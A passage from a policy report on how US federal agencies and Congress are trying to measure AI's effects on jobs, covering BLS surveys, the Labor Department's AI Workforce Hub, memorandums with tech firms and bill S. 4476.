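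Warner and Josh Hawley led seven other senators in a letter saying that federal data on AI lag "significantly" behind private data (U.S. Senate, 2026). Warner's office released it on March 6 with *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact* (2026). The senators asked BLS to consider adding AI questions to the CPS. They also asked for JOLTS to cover the occupations and wages of people who join and leave employers, and how many hires, postings and layoffs are directly related to AI. Finally, they asked BLS to start a new group in its National Longitudinal Surveys, which follow the same people for decades, and to ask its members about AI.

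The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examined these requests in June. Its *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) supports adding AI questions to the Current Population Survey and suggests three short monthly ones, on whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Because the survey also records employment, hours and earnings, researchers could compare users with non-users. The sample would still be too small to show much about AI users in a single occupation.

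The request for a new longitudinal group has the best timing, because BLS already planned to start interviewing a new generation of young people in 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation warned that BLS was designing the questionnaire during 2026. If BLS leaves AI out of the first round, it can add questions later but will have no baseline to compare the answers with. These surveys take years to produce useful results, so they won't settle the current argument over entry-level jobs.

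The request for JOLTS is the weakest. A personnel office can easily count how many people it hired, but reporting each one's occupation and pay is much more work, and some businesses might stop answering. The Foundation for American Innovation estimates that only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month. Employers might also struggle to report how many hires and layoffs were "directly related" to AI. For example, an insurer that lost a client and installed an AI system at the same time would have to separate the effects of the two.

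The foundation would rather add occupation, hours and work location to the quarterly wage records. This would give far larger samples than any survey, and employers already file the records. The main obstacle is that states run the system. Beech notes that a growing number of states already collect some of these details, and a House appropriations draft for 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards for them. Although the senators didn't ask for it, expanding the wage records is probably the most promising response to their complaint.

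By early December 2026 there was no public sign that BLS had adopted the senators' questions for the CPS or JOLTS.

### The request for $38 million

A second U.S. Senate (2026) letter, dated April 21, asked the appropriations committees for $38 million for fiscal year 2027: $10 million to enlarge the CPS sample, $20 million to modernize that survey and $8 million for AI data in BTOS. The letter emphasizes the lack of data on early-career workers.

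A larger sample would help less than one might hope, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. In the earlier example of an occupation with 80 young people in the survey, the margin was about 22%. Doubling the sample would reduce it to

22% / √2 ≈ 16%

and halving it to 11% would take four times as many people. The CPS would still be poor at detecting a 10% fall in young workers' employment in one occupation. It would be more useful for groups of similar occupations, where the starting sample is larger.

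The modernization money may matter more, since a larger sample helps little if people don't respond. As of early December, there was no public sign that Congress had approved any of the $38 million.

### A diary of AI use

BLS's most ambitious plan is to add AI questions to the American Time Use Survey, in which people report everything they did over 24 hours. BLS wants to ask the questions for two years starting in January 2027. The Federal Register (2026) notice appeared on July 10, and comments closed on September 8. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that BLS was still seeking clearance from OMB, and there was no public sign of clearance by early December.

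The questions would cover whether people use AI, for which tasks, and how use varies by occupation and other characteristics. No nationally representative survey has yet linked AI use to a detailed record of how people spend their time, according to the BLS notice quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026). A time diary could show, for instance, whether accountants who use AI spend less time at work or the same time on different things.

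These data could also help BLS correct for AI providers missing from the Warner–Budd database, because the survey would cover people regardless of which company's product they use. But the survey records only one day for each person, so it could not show whether someone who started using AI in March lost a job in June.

### The AI Workforce Hub

The Trump administration's main response to the lack of data is the AI Workforce Hub. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the Labor Department to create the hub with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates GDP. The hub is supposed to combine public and private data, publish regular analyses and plan for different levels of AI impact.

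In April 2026 Taylor Stockton, the Labor Department's chief innovation officer, expected to open the department's AI workforce hub in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). Stockton wanted the hub to become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work". In August, Beech still described it as a plan.

The hub now has a web page but no data that the public can see. The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page says the hub "will be" a research and development lab, and it offers a list of partners and a way to stay in touch. The page may be out of date, because it still calls Keith Sonderling the acting secretary although the Senate confirmed him at the end of September, as CBS News reported in *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary* (2026). But nothing suggests that the portal Stockton described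 has opened.

The 41 founding partners on the list have committed to share "data and insights". They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as employers such as Walmart and PepsiCo, the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn, and Workday and UKG, which sell personnel software. Data from this mix could be much more useful than data from AI companies alone. Job site data can show openings disappearing, and payroll data can show who leaves and who replaces them.

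Anthropic is not on the list, and the page gives no reason. The company may have declined or never been asked. Its absence would matter because much of the current research on AI and employment relies on data from Claude. The list also includes no labor unions, although Stockton called them a "really important stakeholder" in April.

### The memorandums with technology companies

In August 2026 Sonderling told Axios that the Labor Department had signed memorandums of understanding with "a lot of these tech companies". Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* reports that he named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing data on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. The reason given for going to the companies was that "the government does not have the data". Sonderling said the findings will be public.

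A memorandum of understanding usually records what its parties intend to do, and it often creates no duty that a court would enforce. The terms therefore matter, but the department does not appear to have published them. It did publish its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) with the National Science Foundation, which sets out the two agencies' aims and legal authorities, so it does not always keep such documents private.

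Without the terms, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sends a table every month or once gave a presentation. They also can't tell who receives the data. CIPSEA, the federal confidentiality law for statistics, can protect the data if BLS collects them under a pledge to use them only for statistics. If political appointees receive them for policymaking, that protection may not apply, and the companies would have to rely on general laws about trade secrets and public records.

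According to the Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* from May, the department was seeking agreements with technology and Fortune 500 companies to help BLS determine whether AI was displacing workers or changing their roles. The *Policy Backgrounder* warns that companies with the most sensitive workforce changes might decline to take part. This weakness applies equally to a voluntary memorandum and a voluntary law.

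### What the bill would add

Most obviously, S. 4476 would add permanence. A new secretary could let the memorandums lapse, while a law would stay in force until Congress repealed it. The department has already changed leaders once since the senators wrote to it in March. But the bill sets no deadline for the database and provides no money, so an administration that disliked the program could delay it or withhold funding even with the law in force.

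A more practical benefit of the bill would be a common format. If each company negotiates its own memorandum, one may count messages and another paying customers, leaving the department with figures it can't add together. Under the bill, all companies would use the same task categories, and any that wanted different ones would have to argue for them in public.

The bill would also let any qualifying company take part. Under the current arrangement, the department chooses its partners, and a company it overlooks or dislikes has no right to contribute. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, could submit data under it even if the administration didn't want a memorandum with the company, and so could a small, little-known provider.

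The required public database may be the bill's most important advantage. Sonderling promised to publish findings, which need not include the data behind them. He has said that he expects "more augmentation in jobs" and new jobs, and is skeptical that AI will cause widespread losses. He may be right, but an official who already has a view on AI's effects should not be the only person who can check the data. A public database would let economists who disagree with him examine the same figures.

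Confidentiality protections are harder to compare because the terms of the memorandums aren't public. The bill would exempt submissions from public records requests and forbid the department to attribute published data to a company. A memorandum can't create an exemption from a federal statute, but it could be stricter on other points. For example, it could ban sharing data with regulators, which the bill does not.

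### What the memorandums may allow

The memorandums could also be better than the bill in some respects. S. 4476 would bar companies from submitting information less than 91 days old, but under a memorandum a company could agree to send last week's figures. The bill covers statistics on past use, while a company could also describe its plans for the next year, and Sonderling's account suggests that some already do.

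A memorandum could also cover outcome data. Walmart, for example, could in principle tell the department how many cashiers or software engineers it hired before and after adopting an AI system. Under the bill, Walmart would struggle to submit those figures because they would describe an identifiable employer. Such figures from 40 large employers would not represent the whole economy, but they would be more direct evidence about jobs than any breakdown of chatbot conversations.

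The department could also ask follow-up questions. If a company reported that AI now handled half its customer inquiries, officials could ask what happened to the people who used to answer them. The bill's standard tables would make companies easier to compare but leave less room for follow-up questions.

This flexibility also lets a company that negotiates privately choose what data to show, and the department may have reasons to accept a selection that flatters the company. If the department later published a finding that AI had created jobs at its partner companies, readers would need to know which companies supplied data and what the others left out.

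Nothing in S. 4476 would end the memorandums, and the two could work together. The public database could provide comparable figures on AI use, while BLS could use separate agreements to study employment at particular companies. Section 5(a) lists information that a participating company "may not submit", which might be read to include data that the same company sends under a memorandum. The ban probably covers only submissions under the act, but Congress would have to clarify this in the text.

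### Whether BLS could run the program

BLS would take on this work while facing what Axios describes as "plummeting response rates" to its surveys. Beech puts the JOLTS sample at roughly 16,000 establishments, so if 7,000 to 8,000 respond, the response rate is at most about half.

Low survey response would not directly harm the Warner–Budd program, which needs regular tables from perhaps a dozen large AI providers rather than answers from thousands of businesses. Low response may even strengthen the case for the program, because the companies' records already exist and nobody has to fill out a questionnaire. For similar reasons, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh started a task force in summer 2026 to look for new data sources. But private data can't replace the surveys, because BLS would need good surveys to find out what the companies' figures leave out.

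BLS has much of the expertise it would need. It already combines reports from competing businesses, withholds figures that would reveal one company's data, and revises its numbers when it gets better information. It has less experience judging whether a language model has sorted millions of conversations correctly, and it would need people who can do that.

The cost would probably be modest. The PREPARE Act would authorize $7 million through fiscal year 2030 for a similar voluntary program, but S. 4476 authorizes no money. An agency that is already cutting back how often it publishes state job-openings data might reasonably give a new AI database low priority.

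BLS may have a bigger problem with trust than with money. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the jobs data. Economists of different political views warned that interference could undermine confidence in the agency's figures. An acting commissioner led BLS until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, in August 2026. Matsumoto told senators that people must know that BLS bases its decisions on science, not politics.

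Sonderling also thinks BLS has lost the public's trust, but he blames a large downward revision to earlier job figures. Revisions are normal when more complete records replace early estimates, and hiding them would be much worse. Still, his complaint is a problem for the Warner–Budd program, which would probably produce many revisions as new providers submitted past data. If a single revision cut the share of AI use devoted to coding from 50% to 34%, someone would accuse BLS of manipulating the numbers.

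BLS is more likely to be able to defend such a revision with a confirmed commissioner from inside the agency. But S. 4476 puts the Secretary of Labor formally in charge and contains no specific protection for BLS's independence. A company deciding whether to send its data would have to trust the next secretary and commissioner as well as the current ones.

With adequate funding, BLS could probably publish a basic national table every year using data from a few large providers. To publish quarterly figures for individual cities, check how each company sorted its conversations, and run a survey to correct for missing conversations, BLS would need staffing that the bill does not provide.
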